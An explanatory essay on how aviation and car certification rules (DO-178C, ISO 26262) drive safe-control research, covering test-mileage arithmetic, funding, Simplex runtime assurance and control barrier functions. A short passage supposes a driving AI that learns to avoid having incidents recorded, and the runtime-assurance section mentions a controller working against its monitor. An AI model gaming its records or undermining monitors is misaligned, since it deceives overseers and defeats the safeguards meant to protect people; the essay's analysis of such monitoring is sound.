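# Automotive and aerospace certification as a source of safe control research

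## Certification, safety standards and safe control

Certification is a formal finding, by a public authority or its delegate, that a product meets the safety rules that apply to it. Airlines may not carry passengers in an aircraft type that lacks it, and carmakers in Europe may not sell a new model without an equivalent approval. To get a certificate, a manufacturer must submit analyses of what could go wrong, test results, and records of how engineers wrote and checked the software. This evidence is expensive to produce, and manufacturers, their suppliers and government agencies pay for research into making it cheaper or more convincing. Some of that research deals with control systems, the computers and software that turn sensor readings into movements of a rudder, a throttle or a brake.

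People also use "certification" more loosely, for conformity with an industry standard or for a manufacturer's own declaration. The legal differences determine who has to be convinced and what happens when the evidence is poor.

### Who has to be convinced

A government agency assesses an aircraft's safety before the first sale. Under the US statute, as printed in Counsel Stack's *49 U.S.C. § 44704*, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate on finding that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the agency's regulations and minimum standards. The type certificate covers the design, and each aircraft built to it then needs its own airworthiness certificate. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification*, agency staff review the design and how the manufacturer plans to show compliance. The process also includes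 ground and flight tests and an evaluation of the maintenance the aircraft will need. Certification takes five to nine years for a new type and usually three to five for a change to an existing type.

Congress lets the FAA delegate some of this work to qualified people and organisations, including units inside the manufacturers, and has allowed such delegation since the 1920s. In an account last updated in April 2020, the FAA insists that it has never let companies certify themselves and that it stays directly involved wherever a feature is new. At the time, regulators still had the Boeing 737 MAX grounded after two crashes that killed 346 people. The FAA had spent about five years certifying that aircraft, and its pilots and engineers had flight-tested MCAS, the automatic trim function central to both accidents. Congress responded with a law in 2020, and the FAA's present guidance carries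 out one of its instructions, that applicants document certain failure modes and pilot response times more clearly.

Europe regulates cars in a broadly similar way. EU law (EUR-Lex, 2024) defines type approval as the procedure by which an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the relevant administrative provisions and technical requirements. Testing bodies called technical services, supervised by the national authority, check the data for a new type. According to the German carmakers' association VDA, a reform now also requires member states to make regular spot checks on vehicles already on the market and publish the results.

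The United States has no type approval for cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet them. The law requires manufacturers to use "reasonable care" in doing so, according to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026). NHTSA has also run compliance tests since 1968. It can test any new car from any dealer's lot, and a manufacturer that fails faces fines and possibly lawsuits. The American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for US carmakers, calls this "trust-but-verify" and maintains that many carmakers find it stricter than type approval, because the fear of a failed test leads them to build in a wide margin. Carmakers have an interest in that conclusion, and the argument is much more plausible for a property that a laboratory can quickly measure on one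 car than for the behaviour of software across millions of traffic situations.

The federal standards must be practicable and objective, and many concern equipment such as lamps, brake hoses, glazing and seat belts. They contain little about how a computer should drive. That may change. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

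The main reference for the electronics inside a car is therefore ISO 26262, an industry standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2011. No US statute obliges carmakers to follow it, and the National Academies' *Safety Assurance Processes for Automotive Electronics* describes it as voluntary. It still binds companies through contracts and the courts. The conference organiser IQPC reports that the industry regards ISO 26262 as the state of the art, and a manufacturer that departs from the state of the art will have trouble persuading a court that it took reasonable care. SEMA, a US trade body for accessory and replacement parts, warns its members that a company whose product fails to meet an industry standard may expose itself to product liability claims, and that NHTSA could judge the product unsafe. Carmakers pass the obligation down to their suppliers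 in purchase agreements. In Automotive IQ's *The Legal Implications of ISO 26262*, an interviewee discussing European rules for inspecting delivered parts says that a firm that breaks them breaches its purchasing contracts as well as the law. The same interviewee says that many small suppliers cannot afford functional safety staff, and suggests that company groups employ four or five people to follow the standard on behalf of all their members.

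### How severity sets the level of evidence for aircraft

The amount of evidence regulators want depends on how bad a failure would be, so they want more for a flight control computer than for a reading light. Aviation has the most explicit scheme for setting that amount.

The central rule for large aeroplanes is section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness regulations. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular on how to comply with it, sorts failures into five classes of severity and assigns a probability to each. A catastrophic failure is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. It must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen during the service life of all aircraft of that type. Its average probability must be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. Engineers calculate this average by dividing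 the number of times they predict the failure will happen over the life of the entire fleet by the hours the fleet will fly.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at roughly one per million flight hours and guessed that about a tenth of them came from faults in the design of aircraft systems. It concluded that a new aircraft should suffer such accidents less than once in ten million hours. Analysing every hazard together against that total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred ways for its systems to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

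10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Neither the tenth nor the hundred was a precise measurement. The FAA keeps the number because the aircraft designed under it have been acceptably safe in service. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure. A favorable calculation alone does not show compliance if experience suggests that the failure can happen. The agency says the values are not accident-rate goals.

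Such probabilities work well for a valve or a circuit board, which wear out at rates that engineers can estimate. Software does not wear out, but fails when certain inputs trigger a mistake in it. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems is impossible or impractical, so it lets manufacturers rely on development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), severity determines both a numerical target and an assurance level, which fixes how rigorous the development process has to be. Engineers have so far applied numerical targets only to hardware, so software receives only an assurance level.

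DO-178C, written by the standards bodies RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, describes these levels for software. It lists objectives that a company must show it has met, covering planning, requirements, coding, testing, traceability and change control, but it does not prescribe how the company writes its programs. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) gives the number of objectives at each level, and the table lists these beside the FAA's probability limits.

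| Worst effect of a failure | Upper limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | about 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major: significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor: slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | about 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
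| No effect on safety | none | E | none |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but some of the objectives become much harder to meet. *Beyond Tradition* (2023) classes 43 of the 71 objectives at level A as verification, compared with 9 of the 26 at level D, and the tests also become more demanding. For example, a line of code might deploy the spoilers if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle. At level C, testers must execute every statement, so one test with both conditions true is enough. Level B also requires a test in which the spoilers do not deploy. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: both conditions true, only the first false, and only the second false. Real decisions in flight software can have many more than two conditions.

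The FAA's circular describes "acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance, so a company with a better technique can ask the agency to accept it. Engineers call this acceptance certification credit. In practice, companies in both the United States and Europe usually follow DO-178C. EASA, the European Union's regulator, recognises it in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* and expects applicants to satisfy every objective for their assigned level.

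It is hard to establish whether all this effort makes software safer. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014), a critique of the previous edition, found no public evidence of how many defects remain in level A software, or even that it has fewer than software at the lower levels. The overall record was good. More than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and investigators had not attributed the loss of any jet in passenger service to software failing to perform its function. But in some accidents, including one in which an Airbus A320 ran off the runway at Warsaw, the software had correctly implemented requirements that were unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen. The later 737 MAX crashes belong in the same category, since MCAS pushed the nose down as specified, in response to data from one faulty sensor. DO-178C mostly covers whether software is built correctly to its requirements, so someone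 else has to make sure that those requirements are the right ones.

### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

A car has a driver who can often brake or steer out of trouble, and it spends its life in situations that vary a great deal in danger. ISO 26262 takes account of both. Its grades are the automotive safety integrity levels, or ASILs, which run from A, the least demanding, to D. Engineers find the level for each hazard by rating it in three respects:

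- Severity, from S0 for no injuries to S3 for life-threatening or fatal ones.
- Exposure, from E0 for situations too unlikely to consider to E4 for those that take up more than a tenth of driving time.
- Controllability, from C0 for events that practically anyone can handle to C3, where fewer than nine in ten drivers would avoid the harm.

The standard gives the result in a lookup table, but adding the ratings produces the same answer. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. If the total is lower or any rating is zero, ordinary quality management is enough.

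Suppose a fault in an electronic braking system could leave the driver with no brakes in moving traffic. People may well die (S3), drivers brake in traffic on nearly every journey (E4), and few could stop the car some other way in time (C3). The ratings total 10, so the hazard gets ASIL D. If the same fault could arise only while towing a trailer down a steep mountain road, which makes up less than one per cent of driving time (E2), the total would be 8 and the level ASIL B. The harm would be just as severe, and the level would be lower only because the danger arises less often.

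As in aviation, the safety level (ASIL) determines how strictly a company must develop and check its software, and only hardware has a numerical failure target. At ASIL D, that target is fewer than one dangerous random failure per hundred million hours.

### Faults, insufficiencies and the safety case

ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, such as a broken chip or a programming error. A companion standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers harm that a car causes without malfunctioning. It calls this subject "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, and the hazards come from an incomplete specification or an inadequate sensor or algorithm. For example, a camera can mistake a white lorry for bright sky while working exactly as built. ISO notes that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it, and that this gap matters especially where machine learning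 is involved. Neither standard covers deliberate attacks, which fall under a separate cybersecurity standard.

A company must also explain why its safety work is enough to make the product safe. It usually does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument begins with a claim, such as "the braking system is acceptably safe on public roads", breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each one with an analysis, a test or a proof. Because the claim covers only the stated use, a safety case for a shuttle bus on a fixed route does not support using the same software in a taxi.

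### Safe control and systems with their own goals

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) notes that safety in aviation means a state in which risk is acceptable. Safe control, which is narrower and more mathematical, is research on controllers that provably or measurably keep a physical system out of harmful states.

In an example from Pai, an aircraft taxis towards a no-entry sign at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 6 metres per second every second. At speed v and braking rate a, it needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, which is about 20 metres at 30 knots. At that speed, an aircraft 10 metres from the sign is still outside the forbidden area but cannot stop before entering it. The safe states are therefore those in which the remaining distance is at least v²/2a. A controller is safe if an aircraft that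 starts in one of these states always stays in one, in which case mathematicians call the set of safe states forward invariant.

A pilot who takes three seconds to react travels another 46 metres in that time, so a warning has to come at least 66 metres before the sign. The camera in Pai's example has to detect the sign from 85 metres at most, which leaves the software a little over one second to recognise it and raise the alarm.

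Engineers can prove that an aircraft stays within its safe states using a model of how it moves and brakes and a description of the states to avoid, without analysing how the rest of the software arrives at its commands. Safe control research therefore appeals to engineers who want to use components they cannot fully analyse, especially neural networks. Fenn and colleagues study ways to combine these untrusted components with trusted ones so that the whole system can still count as safe.

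Some people who worry about advanced AI have a different kind of system in mind, one with its own goals. Such a system selects actions for their expected effect on some outcome, which may differ from what its designers intended. It need not be conscious or have anything like human desires. A thermostat does not qualify, because it responds to the temperature without comparing the consequences of different actions. A program that searches for the fastest route does compare consequences, but its programmers specified the outcome. The worry is about systems that acquire a goal through training without anyone having identified what it is. For example, a driving system trained to keep the number of recorded safety incidents low might learn to avoid incidents, or it might learn to avoid having them recorded, and the two could look the same on the training data.

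An aircraft that stays out of forbidden airspace is safe in that respect whatever system is steering it, provided that the model of its movement is accurate and the safeguard stays in place. But proof that it will stay out does not show a regulator what the system is trying to achieve. Regulators, customers and courts already create a demand for evidence that a system stays within its limits, and companies pay to meet it. What does that demand produce on its own, and what does it leave undone?

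## How a safety rule becomes a research budget

Manufacturers start paying for research when they have to prove that a product complies with a rule and the usual method costs too much or does not work. Government agencies also pay, because they want the new product to exist or will have to judge it. If somebody finds a better method, a committee of engineers may write it into a standard. An authority may then grant certification credit for it, which lets manufacturers use it in place of older, more expensive work.

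An American project on air taxis went through the first few of these steps. In September 2018 NASA hired three engineering firms to look for alternatives to aviation's normal development process, and the FAA shared the cost. Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020) explain in *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* that companies were designing small aircraft with tilting rotors and many redundant motors, which they expected people with little training to fly eventually. These pilots could not rescue the aircraft by hand, so the software would have to. Developing that software in the usual way would be difficult and "perhaps prohibitively expensive". Some of the most promising control algorithms also adapt to conditions in flight, so engineers cannot analyse all their possible behaviour in advance.

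Peterson and colleagues studied runtime assurance with the stated goal of reducing the time and expense of checking complex aircraft software. A monitor watches the complex software and switches to a simple backup before the aircraft leaves its safe states. Only the monitor and the backup then need a high assurance level, and the complex software has far fewer objectives to meet. An applicant could achieve this largely within methods that the FAA already accepted. The team concluded that the arrangement has advantages for certification. It had an interest in the result, since one of its three firms, Barron Associates, had already developed runtime assurance for the US Air Force. Uber's air taxi division, a possible customer, supplied the concept for the aircraft in the case study.

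### Why testing is not enough

It would be much simpler to run the software until everyone was satisfied that it worked. The trouble is how long that takes.

Suppose a system fails with probability p in any given hour, whatever happened in the hours before. The probability that it gets through n hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn). To claim with confidence C that the true failure rate is below p, a tester needs a run so long that a system with a rate of p would have had only a 1 − C chance of surviving it. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives:

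n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ p

At 95% confidence, the numerator of this fraction is almost exactly 3. For a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, the tester therefore needs about 3 billion hours of testing. That is 342,000 years for one computer, or 34 years for 10,000 computers running day and night. These figures assume that the software never fails during the test. If it fails and the engineers repair it, they have a different program and must start counting again.

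In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked through the consequences in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a whole ten-hour flight. A tester with one copy of a system that just met this target would wait ten billion hours on average to see it fail. These computers are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

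Butler and Finelli also considered two ways to reduce the amount of testing. One is to record how quickly a program improves as engineers remove its bugs, and to extrapolate. In a 1982 experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs on a computer that handles ten inputs per second. But the remaining bugs cause failures less and less often, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

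The other idea is to have several teams write the same program independently and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two of them will fail in the same hour only about three times in 100 million hours. But programmers tend to find the same things difficult. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than would be expected if failures were independent. The versions were fairly unreliable, which made the coincidences easy to see. For programs as reliable as those in an airliner, it might take over a thousand years of testing to find out whether failures were independent.

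Regulators therefore had to either accept a much lower standard of reliability or give up on measuring it, and Butler and Finelli remarked that "neither option is very appealing". Aviation authorities in effect gave up on measuring software reliability and settled for assurance levels. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from figures such as the rate at which testers find defects. According to the passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, its drafters had no confidence in the results of the methods then available. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics on which ISO 26262 draws, recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* also found that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

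The safety rule's one-in-a-billion target led NASA quite directly to fund mathematical research. By 1991 its Langley Research Center had begun a major effort to validate digital flight controls against that target. The researchers planned to calculate the probability of hardware failure and to establish by other means that the design contained no errors. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argued that life-critical computers in airliners demand formal mathematical methods, and that engineers must design the system from the start to keep the proofs manageable.

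It did not follow that proofs would work better than the alternatives. Butler and Finelli pointed out that experiments can compare formal verification with voting programs only at low or moderate reliability. At the levels airliners need, the choice between them must rest on extrapolation or untestable arguments.

### The same arithmetic for cars

Drivers are much less reliable than flight computers, so the target for an automated car is easier, but a company still can't prove by test driving that a car meets it before the car goes on sale. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving the proof would take. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without killing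 anyone. A fleet of 100 cars, driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Since a real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, Kalra and Paddock also asked how far it must drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. It would have to drive until 96 people had died, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. The safer the cars are, the longer this takes. Less serious outcomes take far less driving to measure, and about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would cut the 275 million miles to about 64 million.

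Other estimates differ because they assume different levels of safety. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists estimates of 5 billion miles from Volvo, for a car 50% safer than a human driver, and 30 billion from the supplier Mobileye, for one 99.9% safer. It criticises these models, and one from RAND, for using a bell curve that is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. Better statistics help, but a test fleet of a hundred cars is still too small a sample.

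Ten years later, in September, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven 270 million autonomous miles, close to the 275 million. Waymo had to carry passengers for years to reach that total, so those miles could not have justified the decision to start. Over the 220.6 million miles driven through March 2026, its cars had 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.23 for human drivers in the same areas. The 94% difference is far too large to be chance, but the figure combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not settle Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths. Analysts also caution that the cars drove only on urban roads that had been mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

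RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raises the possibility that releasing cars early, rather than waiting for better evidence, would save more lives overall because the cars would improve sooner. It also notes that a bad crash could turn the public against the whole industry. A company therefore has to decide whether its cars are ready before it can measure how many people they kill. Waymo makes this decision through a formal safety review. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need new methods of showing that their cars are safe, and described work on such methods as a rapidly growing field.

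### What the evidence costs

For aircraft software, the established method works but is slow. Under DO-178B, the edition before the current one, an engineer produced 3 to 12 lines of code a day for level A and 25 to 64 for level D, according to figures from industry experience that include time for all planning, reviewing and testing. At 220 working days a year, a program of 100,000 lines would thus take 38 to 152 person-years at level A and 7 to 18 at level D. These ranges are too wide to be much use for planning a project, but the difference between the levels shows why a company would go to some trouble to get a program into a lower one.

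Synopsys says that certification typically costs $25 to $100 per line of code, or $2.5 million to $10 million for a program of 100,000 lines. The company sells tools for checking code, so it has reason to make the problem look expensive. Other estimates are lower, and a common one is that DO-178B added 20 to 40% to the cost of software. The estimates differ partly because a company that already tests its code thoroughly has less to add.

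The FAA took the cost seriously enough to commission a study, which ran from 2011 to 2014. *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues, 2016) reports the results. The researchers were asked to find ways to reduce the cost without making aircraft less safe. They first looked at the standards for spacecraft, medical devices and other critical systems, and found none better than DO-178B. Most of the people they polled in the industry thought their company's standard was effective. Avionics software had relatively few errors, and the researchers saw no reason to change the process radically. So they spent the rest of the project on techniques for meeting the same objectives with less work.

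The best documented savings came from formal verification and from models that engineers can analyse before they write any code. Engineers at Airbus and Dassault replaced some tests of individual program units with mathematical proofs. This saved the most during maintenance, because after changing the program they could rerun the proof instead of rewriting and repeating the tests. The current standard and its supplement on formal methods, DO-333, explicitly allow this substitution, so manufacturers can get certification credit for using the cheaper method.

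Heimdahl and colleagues also compared two ways to find hazards in a flight guidance system. Their preferred technique, Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, found three times as many safety problems in the requirements as the traditional fault tree. Leveson had invented the technique, so an independent comparison would carry more weight. Looking for safety problems in requirements still makes sense, because mistakes there cause many of the worst failures and cost more to correct the later engineers find them.

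Cheaper evidence can also be worse. The same paper warns that a proof can mislead if engineers make the wrong assumptions or simplify the system too much. It adds that people who check software by hand notice problems they were not looking for, and that nobody knows how much safety a company loses by automating the work. A manufacturer under pressure to cut costs will notice the savings long before it notices the loss of safety.

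### Where the money comes from

U.S. spending on runtime assurance and related methods is hard to estimate because it is spread across task orders on larger contracts, university grants and the salaries of government researchers. The reasons funders give are easier to compare.

The Air Force Research Laboratory paid for Barron Associates' earlier work, a three-year project on unmanned aircraft. The firm said the work was needed because safety-critical aerospace software requires rigorous certification, which existing methods could not provide for highly complex autonomous systems. But the aircraft were meant for military surveillance, and the Air Force certifies its own aircraft, so it was trying to satisfy its own engineers, who are not responsible for protecting airline passengers.

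The laboratory has other reasons too. *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023) profiles Kerianne Hobbs, who started a team there in 2020 to make AI-controlled aircraft and spacecraft safe. Hobbs says that methods of verifying new autonomous systems typically arrive a decade after the systems themselves, and she hopes runtime assurance will fill the gap. Her team also wants to protect the aircraft used for experiments. The Air Force tests new algorithms on a modified fighter and a Learjet at Edwards Air Force Base, and a human takes over if the software leaves the permitted range of speeds. The Air Force would need a safeguard like this even without certification, to avoid losing the aircraft.

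DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, had different aims. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, which began in 2012, paid for mathematically verified software, mainly to stop attackers from taking over military vehicles. Its Assured Autonomy programme, which began in 2017, was closer to the certification problem because it dealt with evidence for systems with learned components.

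The National Science Foundation (NSF) has a programme for cyber-physical systems (CPS), which are machines controlled by computers, and its grants go mostly to universities. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2022), which lists three NSF awards, is typical of what academics do with such support. Older forms of runtime assurance require advance proof that the backup controller is safe. The paper replaces that proof with checks made while the system is running, so even the backup can be a neural network. Its examples are a group of robots and a group of F-16 fighters avoiding collisions. The result might help certify an aircraft, but it is also the obvious next step for a researcher who finds the old requirement too restrictive.

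German public funding has stayed closer to what carmakers need for approval. PEGASUS, which ran from 2016 to 2019 with a budget of about €35 million, brought together manufacturers, suppliers and research institutes to agree on how to test automated driving on motorways. The federal economics ministry paid a little under half. KI Absicherung followed in 2019 with about €41 million and studied how a company could argue that a neural network for detecting pedestrians is safe. It makes sense for the industry to share this work, because a manufacturer gains little from developing its own test method or safety argument if the authorities and its competitors do not accept it.

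Carmakers disclose much less about their own laboratories, but some of their problems reach universities. In 2014, for example, Toyota engineers published models of an engine controller as a challenge for people who develop verification tools. The problem concerned the mixture of air and fuel, which has more to do with emissions and performance than with crashes.

Self-driving start-ups have weaker reasons to spend money on safety. *The effect of AV company business models on safety* (2022), a book excerpt, argues that venture capital commits a company to a timetable of about five years, far too short to develop an automated car and deploy it at scale. Investors and buyers reward visible progress, such as removing the safety driver, and the founders may expect to sell the company before they have to deal with safety. US policy at the time was explicitly non-regulatory, so a company faced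 little accountability until it had a crash. The excerpt argues from incentives and gives no figures for what the companies spent. But if it is right, demand for safety research depends on someone being able to refuse approval, and the prospect of lawsuits does not adequately replace that power.

### Did certification cause the research?

Funding statements are a useful place to start, although they show who paid and not always why. The problems that researchers chose as examples, and the order in which the research and the standards appeared, are also clues to what the researchers had in mind. Four influential papers provide mixed evidence.

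Runtime assurance owes much to the Simplex architecture, which Danbing Seto, Bruce Krogh, Lui Sha and Alongkrit Chutinan described in 1998. Seto and Sha worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which the US Department of Defense funds. As the paper's title indicates, the original problem was how to upgrade control software safely on a running machine, without risking disaster if the new version was bad. The group's standard demonstration was a pendulum balanced upside down. Barron Associates later took Simplex as the starting point for its work on certification, so in this case the method existed before it was applied to certification.

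Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) complicates this history. One of its examples is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler backup based on the control laws of the older 747. The FAA certified the 777 in 1995, so Boeing's engineers had already built something similar before the 1998 paper appeared. The academics generalised a practice that owed at least something to the demands of certification.

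Control barrier functions have a weaker connection to certification. They are mathematical functions that let a computer work out, moment by moment, which commands will keep a machine within its safe states. In 2014, Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada introduced the version that most researchers now use, with support from the NSF. Their example was adaptive cruise control, but no car safety standard required the work, and the paper could plausibly have used a robot instead. Ames and Grizzle had come to the problem from walking robots, and the underlying mathematics goes back to a theorem that Mitio Nagumo published in 1942.

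The strongest case for certification as a source of research is *Reluplex* (2017), in which Guy Katz and colleagues presented a way to prove properties of neural networks. Their main example was a set of networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that the FAA was developing for unmanned aircraft. The networks could run in far less memory than the tables they would replace, but nobody knew how to certify them. Intel helped pay for the research, and Katz and his colleagues thanked an FAA official for his support. Other groups were already worried about neural networks that misread slightly altered images, so somebody would probably have developed similar tools anyway, though they might have tested them on pictures of handwritten digits instead.

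The order of events also suggests that standards have only a modest influence on research. Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* traces the first industry standard for runtime assurance, published in October 2017, to research in the mid-1980s on stopping fighters from flying into the ground. That research aimed to save pilots and aircraft. Certification may still have been a cause, since a committee can only standardise something that exists, and researchers may work for years in the hope of eventual approval. It did influence the later work. From 2012 the team restructured its software to suit any type of aircraft and began working with the FAA on small private aeroplanes and drones. The researchers report that the FAA told them they had found "the golden ring for certifying autonomy", and a working group then wrote the standard.

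This evidence suggests that certification contributed little to the original ideas but much more to their later development. Simplex and control barrier functions would very probably exist in some form without civil certification, because control theorists, roboticists and the armed forces had their own reasons to keep machines out of dangerous states. It is much harder to see who else would have paid to compare runtime assurance with the normal development process for a passenger aircraft, or to find out which tests a proof can replace. That work is laborious and brings academics little credit.

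Certification can also slow new methods down. EASA lets a company keep using its established DO-178B process on new projects if the process has no known deficiencies and has already produced software for a certified product at the same level or higher. The rule is sensible, but it also lets companies avoid the risk of trying a better process. The first company to try one has to persuade the authority at its own expense, and may lose years if it fails. If it succeeds, its competitors can cite the precedent. Few companies want to go first, which is a good reason for NASA and the FAA to pay for the early comparisons.

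## Runtime assurance: a trusted backup for an untrusted controller

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance since 2014 to stop fighters from flying into the ground, and it uses a similar safeguard when testing AI pilots. In both cases, a simple, verifiable system overrides a pilot or program whose behavior engineers can't verify.

### How Simplex works

The usual template is still the 1998 Simplex architecture. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for machines with learned components because completely verifying realistic systems of this kind is still infeasible.

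Suppose a neural network controls the speed of a car approaching a stopped lorry, and the engineers cannot prove that the network will always brake in time. The network is the untrusted controller. It issues a command, such as a throttle setting or a braking force, many times a second.

A monitor checks the command before it takes effect. The monitor receives the car's speed and distance from the lorry, and uses a model of the car to predict what these will be at the next check if the command goes through. It then tests whether the predicted state is in the recoverable set, which is all the states from which the backup controller can still avoid a collision. A car can be outside this set before it has hit anything, like the taxiing aircraft that is too close to a no-entry sign.

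If the predicted state is recoverable, a switch passes the network's command through unchanged. Otherwise it discards the command and connects the backup, which here brakes as hard as possible. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that can slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second and the network holds that speed, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the backup takes over when the gap is between 40 and 42 metres.

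Designs differ in when they return control from the backup to the network. Some do so as soon as the network's commands are safe again, which can make the vehicle switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers. Others wait until the vehicle meets a further condition, such as being on a course clear of obstacles.

### What engineers have to prove

The arrangement's safety depends on the backup keeping the vehicle safe from every state in which the switch can occur.

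To prove that the car will not collide, engineers show that the recoverable set contains no collisions, that the backup never takes the car out of the set, and that the monitor's prediction is correct for any command the network could issue. The car starts in the recoverable set, and at each check either the network's command or the backup keeps it there, so it never leaves.

The engineers do not have to prove anything about the network. The safety argument would hold even if the network's commands were random. They can also retrain or replace the network without repeating the proof, which avoids a lot of work because every change to the software would otherwise require more verification. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, still want some confidence in the main controller, since runtime assurance is not a substitute for it. A network that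 kept triggering the backup would also be of little use.

The design also reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose the network issues a command that would cause a crash once in a thousand hours, and the monitor and backup fail to deal with one such command in a million. If these failures are independent, a crash happens once in a billion hours. Showing that crash rate directly with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of driving or flying without a crash, which is not feasible. Showing the one-in-a-million failure rate with the same confidence takes about three million trials without a failure, which can be done in simulation. But the failures may not be independent, because a network tends to go wrong in unusual conditions, and the same conditions may make the monitor fail. A controller that worked against its monitor would invalidate the calculation.

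*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* removes the need to prove in advance that the backup is safe. Instead, the backup has to propose a complete path to a safe resting state, and the monitor simulates that path before it lets the network's next command through. If the backup later fails to find a new path, the vehicle follows the last one that passed the check. In simulated groups of F-16s, this prevented collisions even though the neural networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

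### Safety filters

A Simplex switch is abrupt. A passenger would notice if a car drove normally until the last moment and then braked with full force. A safety filter intervenes earlier and changes the command as little as possible.

The usual derivation starts with a model of the vehicle:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state, u is the command, f describes how the state changes without any command, and g describes the effect of the command. A function h(x) is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

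ḣ = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u

The filter takes the command that the main controller wants, u_des, and finds the nearest command that does not bring the vehicle towards the edge too quickly:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ḣ ≥ −γh

The positive constant γ has units of one over time. The condition lets h shrink, but more slowly as it approaches zero. In the worst case h decays as h(0)e^(−γt), which never reaches zero, so a vehicle that starts inside the safe set stays inside it. The condition is linear in u, so a computer can solve the problem many times a second. If every safe state has an available command that satisfies the condition, h is a control barrier function.

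For the car, let p be the gap, v the speed, u the braking and b the hardest braking the car can manage. The gap shrinks at rate v and the speed falls at rate u. The car can stop in time if the gap exceeds its stopping distance, so

h = p − v²/(2b)

ḣ = −v + vu/b

Putting these into the condition and solving for u gives the least braking that the filter will accept:

u ≥ b(1 − γh/v)

At p = 50 m, v = 20 m/s and b = 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 40 m and h is 10 m. With γ = 1 per second, the filter requires braking of at least 5 × (1 − 10/20) = 2.5 m/s². It raises a network command of 1 m/s² to 2.5 m/s² and leaves a command of 4 m/s² unchanged. At h = 0 the filter requires exactly b, so it never requires more braking than the car can produce.

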